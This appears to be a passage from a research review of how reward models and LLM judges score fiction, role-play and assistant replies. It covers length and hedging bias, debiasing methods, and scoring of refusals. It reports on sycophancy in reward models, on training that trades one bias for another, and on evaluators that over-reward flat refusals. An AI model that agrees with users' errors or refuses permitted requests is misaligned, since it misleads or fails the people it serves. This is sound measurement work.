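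A reward model that simply gave longer texts higher scores would probably beat chance on the English pairs. A bias toward length therefore probably doesn't explain the scalar models' poor results here, and it could explain some of the better ones. Reporting accuracy on only the pairs of nearly equal length would settle whether length affects the results, and would take little extra work.

### Newer evaluators on writing

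The judges in the table date from 2025. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several newer judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

When simply asked for a verdict, GPT-5.2 got 52.7% right, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, did best, with 63.9% when it reasoned first and 61.6% when it didn't. Giving the judges explicit criteria raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% and changed the others' scores by less than 1.5 points. Differences of a few points mean little on 263 pairs, but all of these models scored far below the best generative reward model, which got 81.8%. Companies have since released stronger models, so the retest shows only that judges were still weak at this task in the first half of 2026.

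Newer scalar reward models also have trouble judging writing. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tests whether evaluators can tell how well a text meets detailed requirements. On the hardest of its three measures, the Llama and Qwen3 versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 score 32.9% and 45.3%, compared with 79.4% for people and 78.7% for Qwen2.5-72B as a judge. The gap is much smaller on the easiest measure, where the two Skywork models score 88.7% and 91.7% and people score 97.9%. Meeting requirements is also a different skill from writing a moving story, but the result suggests that the weakness isn't confined to the older Skywork models tested on WritingPreferenceBench.

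### The best of four stories

StoryRMB contains only stories, and each of its 1,133 items compares one good story with three others. Xia, Peng and colleagues built the items in two ways (*StoryAlign*, 2026).

For 624 items, all four stories come from language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and Qwen-Long. Four other models then scored the stories for creativity, coherence, fluency, characterization and relevance, and gave each an overall score. The researchers measured how far these four models agreed with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four stories make six pairs, so

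$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{6},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of pairs that two models rank in the same order and $N_d$ the number they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If the average across the models was below 0.6, which corresponds to agreement on about 80% of pairs, human annotators ranked the stories themselves. They did this for 230 items. For the other 394, the models' average scores set the ranking and an annotator checked it. If the annotator couldn't decide, the models' ranking stood.

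The remaining 509 items each contain a human story from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts, and three machine-written stories for the same prompt. Here the researchers assumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators to confirm it. The annotators, students of English with bachelor's degrees, were unsure about 91 of the original 600 items, and the researchers dropped those. (The paper's introduction gives a much lower number of human stories, about 250, but only the figure of 509 fits the total of 1,133.)

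A reward model gets an item right only if it gives the chosen story the highest score of the four. The table shows the results in per cent. The dimension columns group the items by the quality on which the chosen story most clearly beat the others.

| Model | All items | Coherence | Creativity | Characterization | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (judge) | 66.3 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 67.6 |
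| Grok 3 (judge) | 62.4 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 62.8 | 69.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 56.8 | 57.7 | 51.7 | 57.2 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B (judge) | 53.5 | 55.8 | 53.1 | 47.0 | 60.4 | 48.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 49.7 | 52.4 | 48.8 | 44.2 | 56.4 | 43.4 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 29.8 | 22.8 | 40.0 | 34.6 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 31.1 | 35.1 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 31.0 | 29.4 | 32.3 | 26.5 | 36.0 | 30.9 |
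| Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | 24.3 | 22.3 | 30.5 | 25.1 | 16.9 | 24.9 |
| InternLM2-20B | 21.3 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 41.2 |
| InternLM2-7B | 18.7 | 18.5 | 18.9 | 18.1 | 15.6 | 25.0 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 17.9 | 9.3 | 13.3 | 19.9 |

The scalar reward models vary widely in accuracy. ArmoRM gets twice as many items right as guessing would, while QRM gets fewer than one in six. InternLM2-20B, the top general model on RoleRMBench, does worse than guessing here, so a good score on role-play dialogue evidently doesn't make a reward model a good judge of stories. Qwen3-8B, a small LLM judge, beats every general scalar model in the table.

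Xia and colleagues say that reward models generally do better on items decided by fluency and worse on creativity and characterization. The StoryRMB figures support the claim about characterization, where the seven scalar models average 24%, about the same as guessing, compared with 29% to 33% on the other four dimensions. Their highest average is on relevance, not fluency. The larger judges don't share the weakness on characterization, since GPT-4o is slightly more accurate there than on coherence or creativity. The scalar models also have difficulty judging character on RoleRMBench.

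### Human stories against machine stories

Xia and colleagues also report that existing evaluators are significantly less accurate on items whose chosen story is human than on items written wholly by models. They conclude that these evaluators tend to favour machine-written stories. Their bar chart of this comparison gives no exact values, but an appendix has figures for one further evaluator, a method in which a language model scores each story. It picked the right story in 94% of the all-machine items and 54% of those with a human story.

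The 40-point drop doesn't by itself establish a preference for machine stories. This method still picked the human story more than twice as often as the 25% expected from guessing, though it was much less reliable than on the machine-written items. GPT-4o can't have had a strong preference for machine stories either. Its overall score of 66.3% means it got about 751 items right. Even if it had been right on all 624 machine-only items, it would still have picked the human story in about 127 of the other 509, or 25%, which is the rate expected from guessing.

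The weakest scalar models quite possibly have a strong preference for machine stories. If QRM never chose a human story, it would need only 27% accuracy on the machine-only items, little better than guessing, to reach its overall 14.9%. But other explanations also fit the totals, and Xia and colleagues' chart doesn't include QRM.

The two groups of items differ in how they were labelled as well as in who wrote the chosen story. Language models helped label 394 of the machine-only items, so other language models might be expected to agree with those labels. But this can't explain all of the 94%. Even if the scoring method got all 394 right, it must also have agreed with the annotators on at least 84% of the 230 items that only people ranked.

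The labels on the human stories raise a more serious doubt. The researchers assumed in advance that the human story was the best and told annotators to check that one. Subtracting the 91 unsure items from the original 600 leaves exactly 509, so the annotators apparently never rejected a human story outright. Earlier research that Xia and colleagues cite found that machine-written stories were three to ten times less likely to pass expert evaluation than stories by professional authors. But the writers on WritingPrompts are mostly amateurs, and it would be surprising if their story were the best of the four every time. The labels would be much more reliable if annotators had ranked all four stories without knowing their source.

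Length may also play a part. The researchers asked the language models for a minimum number of words, while a human story needed only 100 words to qualify. The paper gives only the average length for the whole benchmark (3,011 words), so readers can't tell whether the machine stories were longer.

Xia and colleagues measured variation in sentence length as one possible stylistic cause of the models' errors. People often mix very short and very long sentences, which raises the kurtosis of sentence length. Kurtosis is 23.6% lower in ArmoRM's picks than in the correct choices and 15.6% lower in Skywork-Gemma's, which is consistent with a preference for even, machine-like prose. But sentence rhythm doesn't explain which models fail, because ArmoRM is the most accurate of the general scalar models, and the picks of QRM, the least accurate, differ from the correct choices by only 0.6%.

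Evaluators probably undervalue human fiction compared with polished machine fiction, because the drop in accuracy appears across several kinds of evaluator. How much they undervalue it will remain uncertain until someone repeats the test with blind labels and stories of similar length.

### Comparing the two benchmarks

WritingPreferenceBench and StoryRMB both test how well models judge finished texts, and both reward qualities such as originality and believable characters. The benchmarks test different versions of the same two Skywork models, which do little better than guessing on either. Gemini 2.5 Pro does better than guessing on both, correctly judging about 64% of the pairs in WritingPreferenceBench and 57% of the sets of four in StoryRMB.

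WritingPreferenceBench and StoryRMB differ in who judged the texts. On WritingPreferenceBench, trained annotators scored the texts without any input from language models. On StoryRMB, people ranked the stories from scratch for only a fifth of the items. For the rest, they checked either a ranking from language models or the assumption that the human story was best. This may be one reason why GPT-4o and Grok look capable on StoryRMB while many judges are close to chance on WritingPreferenceBench. Another fiction benchmark, LitBench, takes its labels from Reddit upvotes. Results also depend on how the judge is asked. The scoring method from the appendix works out at about 76% over all 1,133 StoryRMB items, ahead of GPT-4o's 66.3% and slightly ahead of the 75.0% of StoryReward, the reward model that Xia and colleagues trained specially for stories.

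The texts also differ. Language models wrote every candidate on WritingPreferenceBench, so it can't be used to test whether reward models prefer machine prose to human prose. WritingPreferenceBench mixes stories with advertisements and meeting minutes, while StoryRMB contains only stories.

The number of candidates makes the scores hard to compare directly. When a reward model picks the right story out of four, it has ranked that story above three others and so got three pairs right. When it picks the wrong one, it may still have got up to two of the three pairs right. An accuracy of $a$ on sets of four therefore allows a pairwise accuracy anywhere between

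$$a \quad\text{and}\quad a + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-a).$$

GPT-4o's score of 66.3% means it could have ranked the better story higher in anywhere from 66% to 89% of pairs, so it may well judge these stories better than role-play, where it got 69% of pairs right. The smaller Skywork model's 31.0% could mean it got between 31% and 77% of pairs right, a range that includes the 52% to 53% its earlier version scored on WritingPreferenceBench. Even QRM, which scored 14.9%, could in principle have ranked most pairs correctly.

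## Do reward models favour long and hedged replies?

Reward models differ on length. One older model strongly favours long answers, while several newer ones score an answer lower after it has been padded. The results for hedging are more consistent. Nearly all the models score a factual answer lower if it begins with "I'm not sure", even when the answer is right. Vague answers, which are noncommittal but express no doubt, score much better. The studies behind these findings used maths problems, factual questions and ordinary requests to an assistant, and none tested role-play.

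### Padding a correct answer

Long replies are often better because they contain more, so a high score for a long reply doesn't prove a bias. A fair test changes the length and holds the quality fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school maths problems, where adding words doesn't change whether the answer is right. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem many times, and the researchers took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect one (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. Five reward models compared the incorrect solution first with the short correct one and then with the expanded one. If length made no difference, their accuracy would be the same in both comparisons.

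| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer (%) | Accuracy, padded correct answer (%) | Change (points) | Length–score correlation, open-ended prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 | +0.168 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 | +0.088 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 | +0.065 |
| Allen AI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 | −0.061 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 | +0.134 |

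DeBERTa, a small reward model that the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, can't tell a correct maths solution from a wrong one when they are about equally long. Its 83.7% on the padded answers therefore reflects a preference for length rather than skill at maths. The four newer models usually recognize the correct solution, but padding makes them more likely to choose the wrong one, and the accuracy of Allen AI's model falls almost to chance.

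Fein and colleagues call this an overcorrection and attribute it to developers' efforts to remove length bias from the training data. That is plausible, but they had no versions of the same models trained without those efforts to compare. Part of the drop may also come from the padding itself, because a fairly small language model wrote it and any errors it introduced would justify a lower score.

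The last column of the table comes from a different test. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 512 everyday instructions, and the researchers measured the correlation between score and length among replies to the same instruction. Three of the four newer models tend to score longer replies higher, though the correlations are weak and some of the longer replies may have been better. These results show that a reward model can mark down a padded maths solution and still favour longer replies to open-ended requests. For maths solutions, the same correlation is close to zero in all four models.

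### Longer answers than people want

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' judgements with people's. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers. GPT-4o lengthened an answer to each question, with instructions to change nothing else, and then shortened the lengthened version. The researchers compared these two versions with each other, rather than with the original, so that neither would stand out as a rewrite. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

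The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, averaged over four models, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. With about 90 usable pairs, the 26-point gap is too large to be chance, although 60.1% alone is barely distinguishable from 50%. The individual human verdicts are less reliable than the overall rate because, judging from the published agreement figure, all three raters agreed on only about one length pair in six. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that people lean towards shorter answers than about which pairs the reward models got wrong.

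The same method gave a very different result for lists. The reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually preferred it too. The two disagreed on only about one pair in seven, so the preference is strong but not a bias. However, readers who like lists in informational answers would probably not want them in a character's dialogue, and a reward model that has learned to favour lists in general could misjudge role-play.

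The two studies' results on length can be reconciled, because the studies tested different models on different tasks. All four of Bharadwaj and colleagues' models were trained on the second version of the first Skywork dataset, whereas three of the newer models in the maths test belong to Skywork's later V2 series. The maths test compared a padded answer with a wrong one, while the Chatbot Arena test compared two answers with the same content. The first Skywork dataset included pairs designed to counter a preference for length, so such pairs don't reliably remove it.

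### Admitting doubt

The long reply in the smuggler example contains three things that a reader might call hedging. The statement that the manifest may be incomplete is an epistemic hedge, which expresses doubt about a claim. The list of goods that such a ship might carry is vague, because it covers many possibilities without committing to any. The closing reminder that smuggling is a crime is a moral or safety caveat, which has no bearing on whether anything in the reply is true. A reward model could reward one of these and penalize another, so evidence about one doesn't apply to the others.

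For epistemic hedges, Fein and colleagues used questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They compared answers of the form "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Write $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $+U$ for an added expression of uncertainty. A reward model that is competent at the task should then satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I).$$

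Hedging makes a right answer a little less useful and a wrong one a little less harmful, but a wrong answer should never score higher than a right one, however confident it sounds.

The five reward models often break this rule. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the correct answer was hedged. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the maths questions, Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B chose the hedged correct answer over the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The models also preferred wrong answers without a hedge in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The hedge adds only seven words, so length is unlikely to explain these results.

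The labels in some training data would teach a mild version of this preference. The honesty scale behind the Tulu 3 data, for example, lowers the score for needless hedging, but it lowers the score much more for confident mistakes, so it can't explain why a reward model would rank a confident mistake above a hedged correct answer.

LLM judges, at least older ones, show the same weakness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty? (2024)* gave judges a question, a reference answer and a reply to mark as right or wrong. When the reply expressed doubt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 73.7% on one set of correct replies and from 88.9% to 82.3% on another. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy barely changed. Human judges scored 87.3% on plain replies and 87.0% on hedged ones. This shows that people can judge correctness despite hedging, but it doesn't measure whether they like hedged replies.

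In a harder test of the same bias, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's replies to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of cases, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's replies. The judges also marked down replies containing phrases such as "very confidently", though by less, which suggests that they favour plain statements over any comment on how sure the writer is.

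### Vague answers

Vagueness tends to raise an answer's score. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with 100 questions, most of them about research on language processing, where readers need specifics. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to touch on many aspects without giving detail, then wrote a specific version of roughly the same length. The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, and they disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs.

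Two features of the design weaken this result. The paper's authors served as the human raters because the questions required expertise, but they knew what was being tested. The answers may also have differed in more than vagueness. In the example the paper prints, the vague answer is a series of short labelled points and the specific one is continuous prose. These reward models strongly favour structure, so the format could account for part of the preference.

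A reward model can both penalise "I'm not sure" and prefer vague answers. The vague answers in this study sound confident. They make many broad claims that nobody could fault, and express no doubt about them. A reward model that favours confident, comprehensive-sounding text would make both errors. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies used different reward models and neither tested both kinds of reply.

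### Projecting a bias out of the score

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. It relies on the fact that a reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, a vector $h$, just before it computes the score. If hedged replies differ from direct ones along one consistent direction in this space, then deleting that direction should delete the bias. The procedure has four steps:

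1. Collect pairs of replies that are identical except for the hedge, run them through the reward model, and record $h$ at the end of each reply.
2. Average the vectors of the hedged replies, subtract the average for the direct replies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $p$.
3. For each new reply, measure how far $h$ extends along $p$ and subtract that part: $h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$. With $\alpha = 1$, nothing remains along $p$.
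4. Compute the score from $h_{\text{null}}$ instead of $h$.

In most scalar reward models the last step is linear, so $r = w \cdot h + b$ for some fixed weights $w$ and constant $b$. The corrected score is then

$$r_{\text{null}} = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

Suppose a hedged reply has $p \cdot h = 3$, its direct twin has $p \cdot h = 1$, and $w \cdot p = -0.5$ (invented figures). The hedge then lowers the first reply's score by $0.5 \times (3-1) = 1$ point relative to the twin, and the correction removes this penalty. To remove several biases at once, the researchers first make the directions perpendicular so that they don't subtract the same component twice.

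The next table shows, in percentage points, how padding or hedging the correct answer changes accuracy before and after the correction. Zero would mean no bias.

| Reward model | Padding, before | Padding, after | Hedging, before | Hedging, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | −9.4 | +3.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | −30.6 | +1.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | −23.1 | −1.8 |
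| Allen AI Llama-3.1-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | −22.6 | −0.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | −27.1 | −0.8 |

The correction nearly eliminates the hedging penalty in all five models. It also shrinks most of the length effects, whether they favour long or short replies, but barely changes the one in Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, the general benchmark by Malik and colleagues, falls by less than one point. When the reward models picked the best of 64 maths solutions, the length correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

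Removing the whole direction can also discard useful information. In another test, the researchers labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence on answers it got right. For Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, full removal raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. Developers therefore have to tune the removal strength $\alpha$ separately for each model.

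This method mostly removes biases related to length and expressions of doubt, and partly removes a preference for answers in a particular position on a list. It doesn't work well for sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models, or for sycophancy, the tendency to favour replies that agree with the user. On one benchmark, removing the agreement direction from Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B cut its acceptance of users' wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But its acceptance of users' correct suggestions, on questions it had got wrong by itself, also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The model apparently encodes agreement with correct and wrong suggestions in much the same way, so the method can't remove one and keep the other.

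### Other corrections

The simplest remedy for length bias is to subtract a fixed amount from a reply's score for every character, but this can make a reward model less accurate when the better reply is the more elaborate one. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), a length penalty lowered the accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX, from 88.4% to 82.4% on such pairs, while raising it from 49.8% to 59.6% on pairs where the better reply has the plainer style.

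Their alternative is to find the neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, whose activity tracks features such as length, bold text or exclamation marks, and hold them at their typical values while the model scores a reply. This avoids most of the trade-off, but largely because it changes so little. It raised a second reward model's accuracy on the plain-style pairs from 45.7% to 47.6% and slightly lowered FsfairX's. When the researchers used the second model's scores to train a language model, the correction made the replies 2% shorter. The length penalty made them 22% shorter, which is shorter than they had been before this training.

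*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that corrects a reward model by editing its last layer, with separate edits for attributes including length, confidence and hedging. For each new dataset, the method picks the attributes that most influence the scores, without needing to know which replies people prefer. Across five reward models, accuracy on three bias benchmarks rose by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The 18.0-point gain was on pairs where human preference conflicts with style, and it raised accuracy only to 50.8%, no better than guessing.

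Liu and colleagues also checked whether the gains carry over to models trained with the edited reward model. Reinforcement learning with an unedited reward model lengthened Qwen3-4B's average reply from 274 to 331 words. With the edited one, the average rose only to 285, and an LLM judge rated the quality of these shorter replies slightly higher. With a Llama model, the edit also led to shorter replies, with nearly identical quality.

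Other methods retrain the reward model. For each bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add the unwanted feature to rejected replies, then trained the reward models to keep rejecting them. This reduced disagreement with people over vague answers by 23 points. Training against the length bias made the models choose the longer answer less often, but their agreement with people on individual pairs rose by only an estimated 3 points, with a margin of error of about 14.

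In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to reconstruct the prompt from the reply. They reason that a reply that addresses the prompt carries more information about it than padding does. Using the reconstruction error as an extra training signal raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. The model also selected shorter replies, although the method doesn't target length.

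Fixing one bias can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a length penalty during reinforcement learning shortened a language model's replies but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The paper also proves that tests on a fixed set of replies can't always reveal this. A successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to another bias can all produce the same accuracy on such a set, because training leads the language model to write replies outside the set.

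### Curt and hesitant characters

These results suggest that the same curt character could lose under one reward model and win under another. A reward model like DeBERTa would probably score the polite 120-word reply above the smuggling captain's "Grain. You've seen grain before." because it is longer. One like Allen AI's might penalise the extra words as padding and score the captain's line higher, although its behaviour on maths may not carry over to dialogue. The admission that the manifest may be incomplete would probably lower the long reply's score, and the broad list of possible goods might partly offset this.

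Three of these reward models also appear in the RoleRMBench results. Skywork's older Llama model, one of the four that tended to prefer longer answers than people did, does little better than guessing. The two 8-billion-parameter V2 models, which penalize padding in maths, do clearly better. This is consistent with a preference for longer answers harming judgements of role-play, but three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the V2 models differ from the older one in much more than how they treat length.

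The corrections would also need care in fiction, where length and hedging can be part of a character. In an assistant's factual answer, they are mostly incidental to quality, so it makes sense to remove their influence. But a frightened apprentice should sound unsure, and an innkeeper may ramble. Projecting out the hedging direction would stop a reward model from lowering the apprentice's score for every "I think", but it wouldn't make the model penalise the same words from a general giving orders. A length penalty would favour a terse smuggler over the rambling innkeeper, even if both were in character.

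The method of Lu and colleagues comes closest to suiting role-play, because it ties the score to the prompt, and a persona prompt describes how the character should speak. But a line of four or five words gives the network little from which to reconstruct that description, so the method might favour replies that restate the persona over replies that embody it. Researchers could easily test any of these predictions by lengthening characters' lines, or adding doubt to them, for some characters who would talk that way and some who wouldn't, and then comparing the changes in score with readers' choices.

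## Do reward models favour refusals, disclaimers and the assistant's own voice?

They may, but no published study seems to have tested this directly by giving scalar reward models pairs of replies that are equally long and fluent but differ in whether they stay in character. The indirect evidence is mixed. Reward models often score a flat refusal above a softer one that people prefer, but their rankings change with the user's purpose, and two of the models tested ranked full compliance highest even for malicious users. Reward models also favour the writing styles of some language models over others, though the effect is usually weak.

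### A greeting to Obi-Wan Kenobi

The closest evidence to a direct test is a single pair of replies compared by LLM judges. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 50,013 pairs from public datasets and had 21 judges compare the replies overall and on 87 attributes, such as creativity and clarity. In one pair, the user greets Obi-Wan Kenobi, the Jedi master from *Star Wars*. One reply explains that it comes from an artificial intelligence called "Obi" and offers help. The other welcomes a "young Padawan" and asks what brings the visitor to this planet. The replies are similar in length, at 35 and 39 words.

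Twelve judges chose the AI disclaimer and nine chose the in-character reply. Six of seven people who saw the same pair chose the in-character reply, and one expressed no preference.

Eighteen of the 21 judges rated the in-character reply as more creative and more interesting, and none rated the disclaimer higher on either quality. Seventeen rated the disclaimer as more open about its limitations. People described the two replies in the same way as the judges did, so the two groups apparently disagreed about which of these qualities mattered most. Cao and colleagues found this pattern across their dataset, where two judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons.

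One pair can't show how often this happens. The researchers chose 21 of the 23 cases in their human study because the judges disagreed about them, so a close vote was likely. The user also never asked for role-play, and there was no persona prompt, so correcting the greeting is a defensible answer.

Other cases from the study are mixed. When a user mentioned plans to see *Batman Begins*, the judges voted 12 to 9 for a summary of the film, while people voted 5 to 1 for a friendly remark. This looks like an assistant-style prior, since the judges treated small talk as a request for information. But when a user made a pun about stolen lamps, the judges voted 13 to 8 for a joking reply, while people voted 4 to 2 for a long, sympathetic one that recommended calling the police.

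RoleRMBench doesn't measure breaks in character separately either. Ding and colleagues prompted their LLM judges to choose the better reply overall, across all seven abilities at once. A judge could therefore detect that a reply breaks character and still choose it for another reason.

### Five ways to answer a doubtful request

More evidence exists on refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared reward models' scores with people's reactions. They used 45 requests that sound harmless but could serve a good or a bad purpose. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wants to turn the jokes against a particular group. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each request:

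- **Direct refusal:** declines without elaboration.
- **Explained refusal:** declines and gives the reason.
- **Redirection:** declines and offers related information.
- **Partial compliance:** sounds cooperative but gives only general information, and never mentions a refusal.
- **Full compliance:** answers the request.

The user study covered 20 of the requests, and 480 people each read eight replies. They imagined having the purpose assigned to them and rated each reply from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings implied by the published regression.

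| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 5.15 |

Five scalar reward models and a GPT-4o judge then scored the same five types of reply. The researchers gave no purpose for the request, a benign one, or a malicious one. They also added 440 requests from CASE-Bench, a dataset of requests that sound harmful but are harmless in context.

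For the harmless-sounding requests, the evaluators tended to favour full and partial compliance when the purpose was benign, and direct and explained refusals when it was malicious. For the harmful-sounding requests, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2.5 model ranked full compliance first whatever the purpose, while the other evaluators ranked it lower.

Zheng and colleagues also report that people liked partial compliance best of the four types of refusal, but the evaluators often ranked it lowest. When the purpose was malicious, several evaluators ranked direct refusal first, although people liked it least. Yet partial compliance scored high on benign, harmless-sounding requests, so the order must vary considerably between evaluators and requests.

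These results rule out a blanket preference for refusals. They suggest that reward models undervalue gentler refusals, but a gap between their scores and people's ratings isn't always an error. Participants with a malicious purpose also wanted a full answer, and a reward model that matched their preferences would be unsafe. People rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal (4.41 against 4.25), although a partial answer hides that it is withholding something. A reward model designed to reward honesty could reasonably score partial compliance lower.

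### Declining within the story

Suppose a user asks Dessa Vorn, the smuggling captain, how to build a bomb, and she says that bombs aren't her trade. Like partial compliance, her reply contains no formal refusal, but it leaves out even the little information about bombs that partial compliance would give.

How a reward model would score the captain's line therefore depends on why it gives partial compliance a low score. If it does so because even general information might help a malicious user, her line should score well. If it does so because partial compliance lacks stock refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that", her line might score lower than a flat refusal that breaks character. The study by Zheng and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because its partial compliance differs from a refusal in both wording and content.

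RoleRMBench gives only weak evidence on this question. Two of the same reward models did no better than guessing on its safety pairs, but it is unclear how many of those pairs contain a refusal.

The results on stated purpose are more encouraging for role-play. If a stated purpose affects a reward model's scores, a persona prompt that explains why a character is making threats might affect them too. The CASE-Bench results suggest that such context may not always be enough, since most of the evaluators didn't rank full compliance first for requests that only sounded harmful, as much dark fiction does.

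### The highest- and lowest-scoring words

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the models' vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 to 256,000 of them. The top answers were mostly sensible. One model ranked "LOVE" near the top, and another ranked "freedom" first.

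Christian and colleagues also asked for the best and the worst thing ever. Most words that scored well for one question scored badly for the other, but a few scored well for both. These included the noncommittal "depends" and "impossible", which they classify as a refusal. This fits the idea that reward models give some credit to evasive answers whatever the question. But "impossible" could also be a genuine but odd answer to either question, and a word could score well on both without outscoring a good direct answer.

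In the same study, words with negative meanings tended to score higher when the question asked for the worst thing, so reward models don't penalize negative words in every context. But some penalties do seem to apply regardless of context. One 3-billion-parameter model scored "homosexuals" below nearly every other token, including meaningless fragments of computer code. The researchers suspect that names of minority groups often appear in the rejected replies of safety training data. A reward model with such a penalty might give a reply a lower score because a character mentions their own identity.

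Reward models also tend to score common words higher. After the researchers controlled for positive and negative meaning, the effect was statistically significant in two of the ten models for the "best" question, five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". This bias could lower the scores of replies whose characters use dialect or archaic words, although nobody has measured the bias in whole replies.

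### Resemblance to particular language models

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. They took 4,800 replies written by 24 language models to real users' prompts. For each reply, they calculated how probable ten language models found it. Write $P_m(y \mid x)$ for the probability that model $m$ gives to reply $y$ after prompt $x$. The measure of resemblance is

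$$\Delta s_m = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname*{median}_{p \ne m} \frac{\log P_p(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

Dividing by the number of bytes adjusts for length. Subtracting the median of the other nine models removes what makes a text predictable to all of them, such as common words. A positive $\Delta s_m$ therefore means the reply is more typical of model $m$ than of the others.

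The next table gives the rank correlation between this measure and the score for six of the ten language models. The columns are the five reward models from the padding and hedging tests. A correlation of zero would mean that resemblance to a language model has no relation to the score.

| Style of | Allen AI Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | DeBERTa |
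|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.27 | +0.25 | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.11 | +0.19 | +0.17 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.15 | +0.13 |
| Llama-2-13B | +0.04 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | +0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | +0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |

The average size of the correlation across all ten language models is only 0.08 to 0.12. The largest correlation, 0.37, corresponds to about 14% of the variation in how the smallest Skywork model ranks the replies. Reward models also don't consistently favour language models from their own family. For example, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rewards resemblance to Llama 3.1 more than resemblance to Qwen3.

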